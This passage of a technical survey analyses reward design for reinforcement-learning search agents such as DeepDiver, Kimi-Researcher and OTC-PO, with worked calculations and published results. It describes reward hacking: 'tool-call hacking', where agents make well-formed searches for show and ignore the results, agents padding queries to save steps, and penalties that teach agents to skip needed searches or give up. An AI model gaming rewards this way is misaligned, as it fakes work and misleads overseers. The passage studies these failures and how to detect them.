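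DeepDiver's bonus may affect training less than its size suggests. Whenever one attempt earns it, every correct attempt contains a search and earns it too. The reward for a correct attempt rises from 1 to 2, while the reward for a wrong attempt stays at 0. Suppose five of the 14 attempts are correct. Without the bonus, GRPO gives the correct attempts an advantage of +1.34 and the wrong ones −0.75. The bonus doubles both the differences from the mean reward and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by, so the advantages stay the same. The bonus would then affect training only by reducing the relative weight of the separate reward for correct format.

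That calculation uses the formula in *Pangu DeepDiver*, which divides by the standard deviation. The website Paper Notes, in its summary of the later conference paper *DeepDiver*, gives a formula without the division. Under that formula, the bonus would double the size of the update on these questions.

The summary also reports that the rate at which the agent earned the bonus fell from 4.5% in the first ten training steps to 0.1% between steps 70 and 80. Most of the growth in searching came later, between steps 80 and 120. This timing supports the description of the growth as emergent in *DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS version). An early bonus could still have started a habit that later training strengthened, and a run without the bonus would be a better test.

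The low rate also suggests that the software applies a narrower condition than the published one. The published condition, "no attempt without a search is right", is literally true whenever all 14 attempts search, so the bonus should have become more common as the agent learned to search on every question. It became rare, so the software probably requires at least one failed attempt without a search.

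At step 80, Shi and colleagues also switched from a lenient grader to a strict one. The lenient grader scored answers from 1 to 10 and accepted anything from 6 up. The strict grader checked each answer three times and accepted it if at least two checks agreed. Accuracy on WebPuzzle, their set of web search questions, rose from 29.1% to 37.6% by step 120, but barely changed in a run that kept the lenient grader. Stricter grading may therefore have encouraged more searching than the bonus did, since an agent has more reason to check its evidence when the grader is strict.

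Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DeepDiver over-searches, even on simple questions. The version built on the Pangu model averaged 1.37 search rounds on simple factual questions before reinforcement learning and 2.61 after, while accuracy rose from 78.1% to 83.7%. On the harder WebPuzzle questions, the average rose from 1.84 rounds to 2.89 and accuracy from 30.3% to 38.1%. The number of rounds increased slightly more on the simple questions.

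DeepDiver also searched only a little more on harder questions, though its designers emphasized adaptive searching. The version built on Qwen2.5 averaged 2.34 search rounds on the easy and medium WebPuzzle questions and 2.60 on the harder ones. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that Shi and colleagues prompted but did not train to search, went from 1.30 rounds to 1.58, about the same increase.

One of DeepDiver's successful trajectories contains both useful persistence and redundant queries. The question describes a racing driver who once held the record for youngest driver to score points in Formula One and later drove car number 26 in endurance races. The agent sent 12 queries in three rounds of four. A query about drivers who changed seats across three teams appeared in every round, and one about a podium at the German Grand Prix appeared almost unchanged in two, so three of the 12 queries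 were repeats.

In the second round, the agent also searched for "No.26 car F1 endurance racing" and did not find the answer. In the third, it changed this to "No.26 car F1 drivers", and the results led it to the correct answer, Daniil Kvyat. A bonus for every query would have rewarded the three repeats as well as the successful rewording, while a strict penalty for similar queries could have discouraged both.

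How much the extra searching helped depends on the questions and on who grades the answers. Shi and colleagues compared DeepDiver with R1-Searcher on English questions, averaging the verdicts of three automatic graders, each from a different research project. On WebPuzzle, DeepDiver used 14.7 queries per question and reached 26.1% accuracy, while R1-Searcher used 1.9 and reached 13.7%. On HotpotQA, DeepDiver used 10.4 queries per question against R1-Searcher's 2.3, but its accuracy was only half a percentage point higher, at 58.4% against 57.9%.

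These averages hide large disagreements between the graders. On HotpotQA, DeepDiver scored 64.3% to R1-Searcher's 56.7% under DeepDiver's grader, but 44.0% to 54.7% under R1-Searcher's. The two agents also had different training questions and search environments, and DeepDiver was trained in Chinese, so the comparison can't isolate the value of searching more.

### Searches made for show

An agent can also search and then ignore the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and defines it as earning a high reward by calling tools in the correct format and answering correctly, with reasoning that does not depend on what the tools return. One way to detect it is to change the meaning of the retrieved text and run the agent again. If its reasoning and answer stay the same, the agent probably did not use the search results.

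This can happen without a search bonus. Ma and colleagues describe the usual training reward as

reward = λ × format reward + (1 − λ) × answer reward,

where λ sets the weight on format. The formula contains no payment per call, but an agent that already knows the answer can send a well-formed query, ignore the results and earn the full amount. A bonus for each search would pay directly for the same behavior and would presumably make it more common, although Ma and colleagues studied agents trained on format and answers.

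They report two forms of the problem. Some agents reason without using the retrieved evidence, and some fall back on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls whatever the question. To measure the narrowing, they calculated the entropy of an agent's tool use:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ) / ln(K),

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. With four tools, equal use gives an entropy of 1. If 97% of the calls go to one tool and 1% to each of the others, it is about 0.12.

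The entropy fell during training for DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the open web. Ma and colleagues interpret this as tool-call hacking, but the fall alone doesn't prove it, because a competent agent should also learn to prefer web search if it is the best tool for most of the questions. The test with altered results is better evidence because it directly measures whether the agent uses what it finds.

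Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the results helped and, if they did, to cite the useful items by identifier. A step earns +1 if the statement is well formed and consistent and any cited identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. The citation reward for the trajectory is the average of these step scores, or 0 if the agent answered without calling a tool.

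The citation reward therefore includes its own search bonus. An agent that answers immediately earns 0, while one that makes a single call and reports on it correctly earns 1. Because the reward is an average, further calls don't increase it, much as in R1-Searcher's first stage. An agent could earn the full citation reward by making one pointless call and stating that the results did not help.

Ma and colleagues add another reward for judgments that depend on the evidence. After the agent marks results as helpful, the software degrades the supporting evidence and measures how far the agent's probability of answering "yes" falls. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the reward is 0.60. If it falls only to 0.88, the reward is 0.02, because the agent would have called the results helpful almost regardless of their content.

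## Discounting long trajectories, as in Kimi-Researcher

Kimi-Researcher's training makes a correct answer worth less when it takes more steps, or turns. Under the rule in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), step i of a correct trajectory with T steps earns

r × γ^(T − i),

where r is the reward for the outcome and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The last step earns r in full, the one before it earns γ × r, and earlier steps earn progressively less. If r is 1, the first step earns:

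| Steps in the trajectory | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 23 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

A correct final answer earns the same reward no matter how long the agent took to reach it. The discount reduces the reward for earlier decisions, such as an opening query that started a long detour.

Discounting is standard in reinforcement learning, but nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Song and colleagues also set γ to 1 for R1-Searcher, so discounting did not make a correct answer after one retrieval worth more than the same answer after eight. This is partly due to the choice of algorithm. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) explains that GRPO usually treats a whole trajectory as one action, which leaves no later steps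 to discount over. For Kimi-Researcher, Moonshot AI mainly used REINFORCE, which can give every step its own reward.

### When another step pays

In the earlier invented example, if each search takes one step and the answer takes another, the first step of a trajectory with n searches has an expected reward of p(n) × γ^n, counting a wrong answer as 0:

| Searches | Chance of a right answer | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
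|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.60 | **0.486** | 0.542 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.467 | **0.549** | 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.426 | 0.529 | **0.624** |

The agent should stop after two searches at γ = 0.9, after three at 0.95 and after four at 0.99. One more search pays when

γ × p(n+1) > p(n).

At γ = 0.9, a search therefore has to raise the chance of a right answer by about 11% of its current value. The third search raises it from 0.60 to 0.64, an increase of less than 7%.

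A fixed price per search instead requires a minimum gain in percentage points. The discount's condition can be rewritten in that form as

p(n+1) − p(n) > (1 − γ) × p(n+1),

which shows that the price of a step is proportional to the chance of success. Suppose a search on a hard question raises that chance from 0.05 to 0.06. At γ = 0.9 the step costs 0.006, so the search is worth running, but at a fixed price of 0.02 it is not. On an easy question where a search raises the chance from 0.90 to 0.95, the discounted step costs 0.095 and the agent should answer immediately, while the fixed price would favor searching.

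The two rules differ most when the evidence takes many searches to find. Suppose an agent has no chance of a right answer until it has run ten searches, and then a 15% chance. With a fixed penalty of 0.02 per search, its expected reward for running the ten searches is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so it does better by giving up at the start, for a reward of 0. With a discount of γ = 0.9, the expected reward is 0.15 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.05, so searching is better than giving up. A fixed penalty can make the reward for a slow right answer lower than the reward for a quick wrong one, but discounting can't, because it never reduces the reward for a right answer below 0.

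### Why the discount leaves out failures

Moonshot AI applies the discount only to correct trajectories. If wrong answers earned −1 and were also discounted, then at γ = 0.95 the first step would receive −0.81 in a five-step failure but only −0.32 in a 23-step one. An agent that expected to fail could therefore reduce its penalty by searching longer. If it had a 10% chance of a right answer however much it searched, its expected reward would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80 for answering immediately and −0.26 for running 22 searches first. When the discount applies only to correct answers, those searches lower the expected reward from −0.80 to −0.87.

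If wrong answers earn 0, the discount can't change their reward. The best number of searches depends on the reward for a wrong answer, which Moonshot AI has not published. In the running example with γ = 0.9, two searches are best if a wrong answer earns 0, and three if it earns an undiscounted −1.

Leaving out failures also means that the discount does nothing to shorten them. A wrong answer after 50 steps costs no more than one after five. Other parts of the reward may help. According to an undated summary on the Kimi website, the agent also loses reward for invalid tool calls and for exceeding its limits on context or steps. (The summary misdates the announcement by a year, so its details are less certain.)

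### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

A discount need not reduce accuracy. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for an agent choosing from a finite set of policies, where a policy is a complete way of behaving. If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy under the discount has the highest possible chance of success and, among the policies that share it, the shortest successful trajectories. A policy that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell's work in 1962. The proof uses an approximation for γ near 1:

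expected reward ≈ p × (1 − (1 − γ) × (L − 1)),

where p is the chance of success and L the average length of the successful trajectories. As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks toward zero, so it can only decide between policies with the same p.

In the running example, "close enough" means above 0.64 / 0.65, or about 0.985. The agent then still runs all four useful searches, but it has a reason to skip a fifth that adds nothing, which it wouldn't have under a correctness-only reward.

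Long research tasks can need a γ closer to 1. Suppose 20 more steps would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.50 to 0.60. With γ = 0.99, the longer trajectory is worth only 0.49, so the agent earns more by stopping early, even though it loses ten points of accuracy. With γ = 0.995, the longer trajectory is worth 0.54, so continuing earns more. A designer who uses one γ for every question has to set it for the question that needs the highest value, which is hard to identify in advance.

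Ayoub and colleagues also describe discounting as equivalent to a small penalty per step. The equivalence is limited because L in their approximation covers only successful trajectories, while an ordinary per-step penalty would also apply to failed ones.

In tests of the discount on mathematics problems, GRPO training multiplied the correctness reward by a factor that shrank as the number of reasoning tokens grew. The format reward was not discounted, so that the model would not save tokens by dropping the required structure. Responses became substantially shorter, and accuracy matched that of a model trained without the discount. The result may not carry over to search, since a search can bring in information that the model could not have produced by reasoning for longer.

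### Fewer steps without fewer queries

Kimi-Researcher's discount depends on the number of steps, and one step can include a lot of searching. The agent has a parallel search tool, a text browser and a tool for running code. It averages 23 steps and over 200 web addresses per task, or about nine per step. ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher* reports a maximum of over 70 search queries in one trajectory.

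An agent can therefore shorten its trajectory without searching less. If it sends the queries about Jed Hoyer's and John William Henry II's birth dates in the same step, it needs two steps instead of three, and the first step's reward at γ = 0.9 rises from 0.81 to 0.90.

The same incentive can produce wasted queries. On the perfume question, the agent could save a step by guessing the singer, sending the query about the fragrance together with queries about the birthplaces of ten well-known singers. If Britney Spears is among them, the agent can answer in the next step:

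| Way of answering the perfume question | Steps | Queries | First step's reward at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trajectory that Search-R1 produced | 4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| The same without the needless third search | 3 | 2 | 0.81 |
| The fragrance and ten guessed singers at once | 2 | 11 | 0.90 |

The discount correctly favors dropping the third search, but it favors the 11-query trajectory even more. Moonshot AI does not report this behavior. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) includes a trajectory that shows a mild form of it in another agent trained with a per-step discount. Asked what an adult male beetle of the family Micromalthidae will have eaten by the time it dies, the agent decided to use several queries "to cover bases". It sent four to Google Scholar in one round, including "Micromalthidae adult male feeding" and "do Micromalthidae adults feed", and answered correctly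 in the next round (the beetle eats only its mother). The near-duplicate query did not reduce the reward. However, one example can't show that the discount caused this behavior, and the agent's tools allow several queries per call anyway.

Running more calls per step can also be a real improvement. In *W&D* (2026), agents that called tools in parallel needed far fewer turns on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With parallel calls, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort reached 62.2%, compared with 54.9% for GPT-5 at high effort. These agents were not trained with a discount, so the result shows only that agents can take fewer turns and still answer well.

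Whether to count steps or queries depends on what the designer wants to save. Steps largely determine how long a user waits, while queries determine the search fees and how much text the model has to read. A designer could put the number of queries in the exponent instead of the number of steps. The count would then have to include the current step's queries as well as later ones, because otherwise the queries in the first step would not add to the discount.

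### Moonshot AI's results

During training, Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot AI attributes this rise almost entirely to reinforcement learning. With four attempts per question, the model answered 40.17% of the exam's questions correctly at least once. It averaged 69% on xbench-DeepSearch over four runs.

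None of this can be attributed to the discount. Moonshot AI did not publish the value of γ or compare the agent with one trained without discounting. The training also included tasks designed to require tools, automatically generated questions, and a context manager that lengthened trajectories. According to ThakiCloud, Moonshot AI discarded some of the failed trajectories to keep the model's choices from becoming too uniform. Discarding failures weakens the training signal against wrong answers, including those caused by stopping too early, so it could change the effect of any given γ.

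The average of 23 steps is only weak evidence about γ. Going from 12 steps to 23 is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of a right answer by at least 1.76 when γ is 0.95, or by at least 1.12 when γ is 0.99. A value near 1 therefore seems more likely, but hard enough questions could justify 23 steps at either value.

### Training with and without a discount

*IterResearch* comes closest to a direct test in a search agent. Chen and colleagues used the same formula with γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their agent, built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, rewrites a report of its findings after every round and discards the older history. They compared it with a version trained with ordinary GSPO, and with the starting model, which had learned only from recorded examples:

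| Version | Average turns | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | Xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded examples only | 16.45 | 45.5% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 65.0% |
| GSPO without a discount | 19.13 | 48.3% | 38.3% | 45.6% | 67.0% |
| GSPO with γ = 0.995 | 18.04 | 49.1% | 37.3% | 45.2% | 71.0% |

The discount reduced the average number of turns by 5.7%. Both reinforcement-learning runs lengthened trajectories relative to the starting model, but the increase was about 40% smaller with the discount. Average accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, mostly because of Xbench-DeepSearch. The agent trained with the discount scored 1.0 point lower on BrowseComp and 0.4 points lower on BrowseComp-zh, the two benchmarks on which it wrote the most text per question. A discount should do the most harm on such benchmarks, but these differences are too small to establish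 that it did.

The discounted version also dropped a few training samples (less than 1% of the data) to balance the load across processors. This probably had little effect.

A small effect is plausible because the discount was mild. Training trajectories had at most 32 rounds, and the first step of a correct 32-round trajectory still kept 86% of its reward. Chen and colleagues cite the training reward as another sign of growing efficiency. It rose by 30.9%, from 0.55 to about 0.72, which was more than the relative gain in accuracy on either version of BrowseComp. But shorter trajectories can't explain most of that rise, because cutting every correct trajectory from 32 rounds to one would have raised the average reward per step by only about 8%. The rise must have come mainly from the agent answering more of its training questions correctly.

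As with small search penalties, standardizing the rewards can make a mild discount much stronger. Chen and colleagues compare each step's reward with the average over all steps of all trajectories on the same question. Suppose a group contains only two trajectories, both correct, one with five steps and one with 20. At γ = 0.995, their first steps earn 0.98 and 0.91, but the advantages are +0.66 and −1.81, so the update would strongly discourage the first step of the longer trajectory even though that trajectory succeeded. Moving γ closer to 1 would barely change these advantages. Chen and colleagues chose questions that the starting model got right between one and three times out of five, and sampled 16 trajectories for each, so groups with only correct trajectories were probably rare, at least at the start of training.

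Other experiments vary γ more widely, but not in search agents. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ led to fewer turns, approaching the number that binary search needs. However, the agent in this game can't save turns by stopping early with a plausible answer, as a search agent can.

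*Learning to Explore* (2026) varied γ between 0.5 and 1.0 for agents working on text-based tasks and graphical interfaces. The average number of steps rose with γ in every environment, and the agents explored too much as γ approached 1. In this paper, however, γ discounts a reward for exploring, so a low value takes away that reward instead of making a slow success worth less.

### Ranking each step by the shortest path

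ReasonRAG uses a discount to choose training examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, score a partial trajectory by completing it k times and averaging the discounted results:

score = (1/k) × Σ (correctness of completion × α^(total steps in the trajectory)).

Correctness is a number from 0 to 1, such as the F1 score, and α plays the role of γ. The steps are writing a query, extracting evidence from the results, and answering, so every search adds two steps.

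For example, with α = 0.9 and three completions for each possible next step, a step that leads to right answers after three and five steps and to one wrong answer scores (0.73 + 0.59 + 0) / 3 = 0.44. A step that leads to right answers after five, seven and seven steps scores (0.59 + 0.48 + 0.48) / 3 = 0.52, which is higher because all three answers are right, even though they take longer to reach.

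Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to explore many possible steps on questions from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and collected 13,289 pairs of steps, one better than the other. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better step in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

DPO uses these scores only to rank the two steps, so α matters less than one might expect from the formula. If one step leads to a right answer after three steps in total and another after five, their scores are 0.73 and 0.59 at α = 0.9, or 0.97 and 0.95 at α = 0.99. Both differences exceed the 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues required, so both values of α produce the same training pair. DPO also gives that pair no less weight than one in which the worse step leads to a wrong answer.

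Completing every partial trajectory was too slow, so a language model scored the unfinished reasoning against the known answer instead. One question was which of two films, *Il Coraggio* or *Shark Monroe*, had the director who died later. The judge gave 88 to a complete and correct chain of searches, and 15 to a correct start that had covered only one film. The number of steps the agent still needs can't be determined from the score of an unfinished trajectory, so the discount is based on less information about length than the formula calls for.

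ReasonRAG averaged an F1 score of 42.3 on five question sets after training on about 5,000 questions, while Search-R1 averaged 40.7 after training on 90,000. ReasonRAG still searched repeatedly, and its accuracy leveled off after two or three retrieval rounds on the simple questions in PopQA and after three to five on multi-hop questions. The two systems differ in training data and algorithm as well as reward, so comparing them can't show how much the discount contributed.

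## Penalties on every search, and agents that stop too early

Unlike a discount, a flat search penalty charges the same amount for every search, however hard the question. A designer can subtract it from the reward of every trajectory, or gate it so that only right answers pay. The additive penalty gives the expected reward used in the break-even rule, p(n) − c × n, and the gated one gives

p(n) × (1 − c × n),

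where p(n) is again the chance of a right answer and c the penalty per search. In the earlier invented example, the two compare as follows:

| Searches | Chance of a right answer | Additive, 0.05 | Gated, 0.05 | Additive, 0.25 | Gated, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | **0.30** | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.25 | **0.375** |
| 2 | 0.60 | **0.50** | 0.540 | 0.10 | 0.300 |
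| 3 | 0.64 | 0.49 | **0.544** | −0.11 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.520 | −0.35 | 0.000 |

At a penalty of 0.05 per search, the agent should stop after two searches if the penalty is additive and after three if it is gated. At 0.25, the additive penalty makes zero searches best, even though the first search would raise the chance of a right answer from 30% to 50%. An agent trained on that reward stops too early because stopping earns a higher reward. Under the gated penalty, one search is still best.

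On hard questions, an additive penalty can make it best for the agent to give up, as in the earlier example of an answer that takes ten searches to find. With a gated penalty of the same size, those searches would still be worth running. But gating doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Suppose an agent is right 50% of the time from memory and 55% of the time after two searches. With a gated penalty of 0.05 per search, its expected reward is 0.500 if it guesses and 0.495 if it searches.

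*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models with this gated penalty, at 0.05 per search and a limit of three searches. Average accuracy over seven question sets was lower than with training on correctness alone, falling from 38.1% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5 and from 40.7% to 36.2% for Llama 3.2. The drop for Qwen2.5 ranged from 1.7 points on PopQA to 7.1 on HotpotQA.

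The penalty did remove needless searches. The penalized Qwen2.5 model skipped the search on 76.8% of the questions it could answer from memory, while the model trained on correctness alone almost never skipped it on such questions. But when the penalized model skipped the search, it was right only 36.1% of the time. Searching would not have fixed all of the wrong answers, since search agents also fail on many of these questions, but the drop in overall accuracy shows that it would have fixed some.

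Some designers apply a single penalty if the agent searches at all, which discourages the first search but adds no penalty for later ones. MMSearch-R1, an agent that searches with both text and images, multiplies the reward for a right answer by 1 − p if the trajectory contains any tool call. With p = 0.1, the expected rewards in the running example are 0.30, 0.45, 0.54, 0.576 and 0.585 for zero to four searches, so four searches are best.

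Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ProMMSearchAgent* that this reward penalizes the agent for correctly searching when it can't answer a question from memory. But a right answer after a search still earns 0.9 and a wrong guess earns 0, so guessing is the better choice only when it succeeds more than 90% as often as searching. Their agent, trained without a search penalty, beat MMSearch-R1 by 5.1 points on one set of questions about images, but it also had different training data and a different search environment.

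### How OTC-PO scores a trajectory

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced OTC-PO, the best-known penalty on tool calls, in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. They give two reasons for wanting fewer calls. One is that every call takes time and money, in training and in use. The other is "cognitive offloading", a psychology term for relying on outside aids instead of one's own mind. They argue that an agent that always calls a tool gets little practice at reasoning without one.

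As evidence, they point out that larger models searched more. When trained with PPO on correctness alone, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.28 searches per question on Natural Questions, compared with 1.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model, although the larger model presumably knows more. With GRPO, the averages were 1.70 and 1.43, so the algorithm explains much of the gap under PPO.

The argument has better support in mathematics, where the tool runs code. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, used a penalty to train a model to make fewer code calls, then tested it without the tool. The model scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, than one trained without the penalty. The result may not carry over to search, because a model can work through a calculation without a tool but can't use reasoning to recover a fact it never learned.

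Wang and colleagues assume that each question has a smallest number of calls with which a given model can reach the right answer. The PPO version of OTC-PO doesn't try to estimate that number. It gives a trajectory with m calls the score

tool score = cos(m × π / (2m + c)),

where c sets how quickly the score falls. For search, Wang and colleagues set c to 4, the limit on turns. The score is then 1 for no calls, 0.87 for one, 0.71 for two, 0.59 for three and 0.50 for four.

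The GRPO version compares m with n, the fewest calls yet seen in a correct trajectory on the same question. When n is at least 1, the formula simplifies to

tool score = sin(π × m / (m + n)).

If n = 2, a trajectory with two calls scores 1, one with four scores 0.87 and one with eight scores 0.59, though the search experiments didn't allow as many as eight. The score depends only on the ratio of m to n, so making twice the minimum number of calls always lowers it by 13%, whether that means one extra call or five. When n is 0, the ratio is undefined, and the GRPO version uses the cosine formula instead.

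In both versions, the final reward is

reward = α × tool score × correctness,

with α = 1 in the main experiments. A wrong answer therefore earns 0 however few calls it used.

### Why OTC-PO multiplies instead of adding

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the tool score to the correctness reward. The agent then learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls, without answering correctly. With the cosine formula, a wrong answer without any search gets a tool score of 1 and a correctness reward of 0, for a total of 1. Two searches lower the tool score by 0.29, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 29 percentage points, which few searches do on a hard question.

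Multiplication prevents that, but a format reward can partly bring the problem back. If the agent also earns points for a well-formed answer, the tool score multiplies those points even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and correct format 0.2. Under the PPO formula, a wrong guess without searching earns 0.20, and a wrong answer after four searches earns 0.10. On a question where guessing never works, the agent should run two searches only if they give it at least an 8% chance of answering correctly. Wang and colleagues accept this because they think a wrong answer might as well use few searches, and because the difference in reward between right and wrong answers remains large.

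They also offer a proof that multiplication preserves accuracy. The best policy in the proof answers every question correctly, which no real search agent does. When an agent has to choose between a quick policy that is often wrong and a slow one that is right more often, multiplication can still favor the quick one. In the running example, the PPO formula gives

| Searches | Chance of a right answer | Tool score | Expected reward |
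|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | **0.433** |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.424 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.376 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.325 |

One search is best, although three more would raise the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points. A larger c would help. For example, two searches are best at c = 10.

Raising α also multiplies the reward for a right answer, so it does not make the penalty stricter. With α = 2, the 7-billion-parameter model made 1.57 calls on Natural Questions instead of 1.04, and its accuracy fell from 0.446 to 0.354. Wang and colleagues think larger rewards change too much with each call for the agent to learn from them.

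### A minimum that can only fall

In the GRPO version, n is the lowest number of calls used so far in any correct trajectory for the same question. Wang and colleagues kept this minimum across passes through the training data because that made training more stable than taking a new minimum from each group.

A lucky guess lowers the record just as a reliable short path would. If the agent has a 5% chance of guessing an answer correctly and tries 20 times during training, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. One success permanently sets n to 0. A right answer after two searches then earns 0.71 instead of 1, even though guessing would still fail 19 times out of 20.

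The best number of searches in the running example falls with the record:

| Searches | Expected reward if n = 2 | Expected reward if n = 1 | Expected reward if n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.300 |
| 1 | – | 0.500 | **0.433** |
| 2 | 0.600 | **0.520** | 0.424 |
| 3 | **0.609** | 0.453 | 0.376 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.382 | 0.325 |

(Dashes mark cases in which a right answer would itself lower n.) The agent should run three searches while the record stands at two, then two, then one. Since its guesses are right 30% of the time, the record will almost certainly reach zero if the agent ever tries guessing.

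Searching is still the better policy on some questions. If the agent guesses right 5% of the time and is right 80% of the time after two searches, its expected reward for searching is still 0.57 with n at 0. But the reward now penalizes both searches as unnecessary, and if the agent learns to skip searches on such questions, that habit can spread to others.

*LightSearcher* (2025) similarly records the fewest calls used in a successful trajectory and lowers the reward exponentially for calls beyond that number. It counts an answer as successful once its F1 score passes a threshold, so a partly correct answer could also lower the recorded minimum.

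### What the saved calls cost

Wang and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, whose questions mostly need one fact, and on HotpotQA, whose questions usually need two. They compared OTC-PO with their own runs of Search-R1:

| Model and algorithm | Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: calls | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | Correctness only | 0.403 | 1.74 | 0.279 | 1.72 |
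| 3B, PPO | OTC-PO | 0.355 | 1.01 | 0.260 | 1.03 |
| 3B, GRPO | Correctness only | 0.404 | 1.43 | 0.312 | 1.80 |
| 3B, GRPO | OTC-PO | 0.444 | 1.01 | 0.365 | 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | Correctness only | 0.449 | 3.28 | 0.380 | 3.74 |
| 7B, PPO | OTC-PO | 0.446 | 1.04 | 0.383 | 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | Correctness only | 0.399 | 1.70 | 0.341 | 2.11 |
| 7B, GRPO | OTC-PO | 0.444 | 0.99 | 0.366 | 1.01 |

The 7-billion-parameter PPO model cut its calls on Natural Questions by 68% and lost almost no accuracy. However, the control run made many calls that could be cut. The version of Search-R1 in *SAAS* averaged only 1.25 searches per question, so a penalty could not have saved two calls per question.

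The two models were almost equally accurate, but they answered somewhat different sets of questions correctly. The OTC-PO model was right and the control wrong on 6.5% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 6.9%. The penalty seems to have helped on some questions, perhaps because the agent retrieved fewer distracting passages, and hurt on about as many others.

The 3-billion-parameter PPO model lost 4.8 points on Natural Questions. It scored 0.355 with about one search per question, barely above the 0.348 of an ordinary retrieval system of the same size that fetches documents once and uses no reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA, the PPO model scored 0.260 and the retrieval system scored 0.255. OTC-PO appears to have trained this model to search once whether the question needed no searches or two.

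With GRPO, OTC-PO improved accuracy at both model sizes. This is probably in part because it delayed the collapse that tends to occur with GRPO in this setting, so the agent had more useful training. Wang and colleagues also used a different prompt, which told the agent to search only when it lacked knowledge and to "make every search call count". The prompt may account for some of the reduction in searches.

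The 7-billion-parameter PPO model was more accurate than its control on each of five question sets not used in training. The GRPO model averaged fewer than one call per question on four of the five. On TriviaQA, it averaged 0.43 calls and accuracy still rose from 0.578 to 0.597. But on the multi-hop questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, it averaged 0.94 calls and accuracy fell from 0.340 to 0.311.

A comparison with another training method suggests that OTC-PO may be less accurate than it could be. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the reward to the answer's F1 score multiplied by the share of calls after which the model becomes less uncertain. Their agent averaged 38.8% on three sets of multi-hop questions with 2.24 calls, against 29.9% with 1.76 calls for OTC-PO. But they copied the OTC-PO scores from the original paper, and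 their own agent had first learned from recorded examples, so something other than the reward could easily explain the gap.

### Collapse to no searches

A search penalty can also reduce searching too far, until the agent makes almost no calls. In a preliminary study, *SAAS* trained an agent to answer correctly while applying a fixed penalty to search calls. Searches fell sharply, accuracy fell below that of the run without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. *SAAS* attributes this to the penalty suppressing necessary searches, and also argues that a fixed penalty becomes outdated as the agent learns to answer more questions from memory. The second explanation seems less convincing, because a penalty should do less harm as the agent needs fewer searches.

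When the penalty starts also matters. *SAAS* normally trains on correctness alone until validation performance stops improving, then adds a more selective penalty. Applying the same penalty from the start lowered average accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%, while searches fell only from 1.13 to 0.95 per question. That drop in searches seems too small to explain a loss of almost five points. The agent probably also didn't learn to search as well, because the penalty discouraged searching before the agent had practiced writing queries and using the results.

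Ye and colleagues retrained OTC-PO on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. On GAIA, the results were good:

| Model | Success, untrained | Success, OTC-PO | Calls, untrained | Calls, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% | 28.1% | 8.27 | 4.14 |
| 9B | 40.2% | 40.6% | 8.26 | 5.01 |
| 27B | 51.3% | 52.1% | 10.66 | 5.57 |

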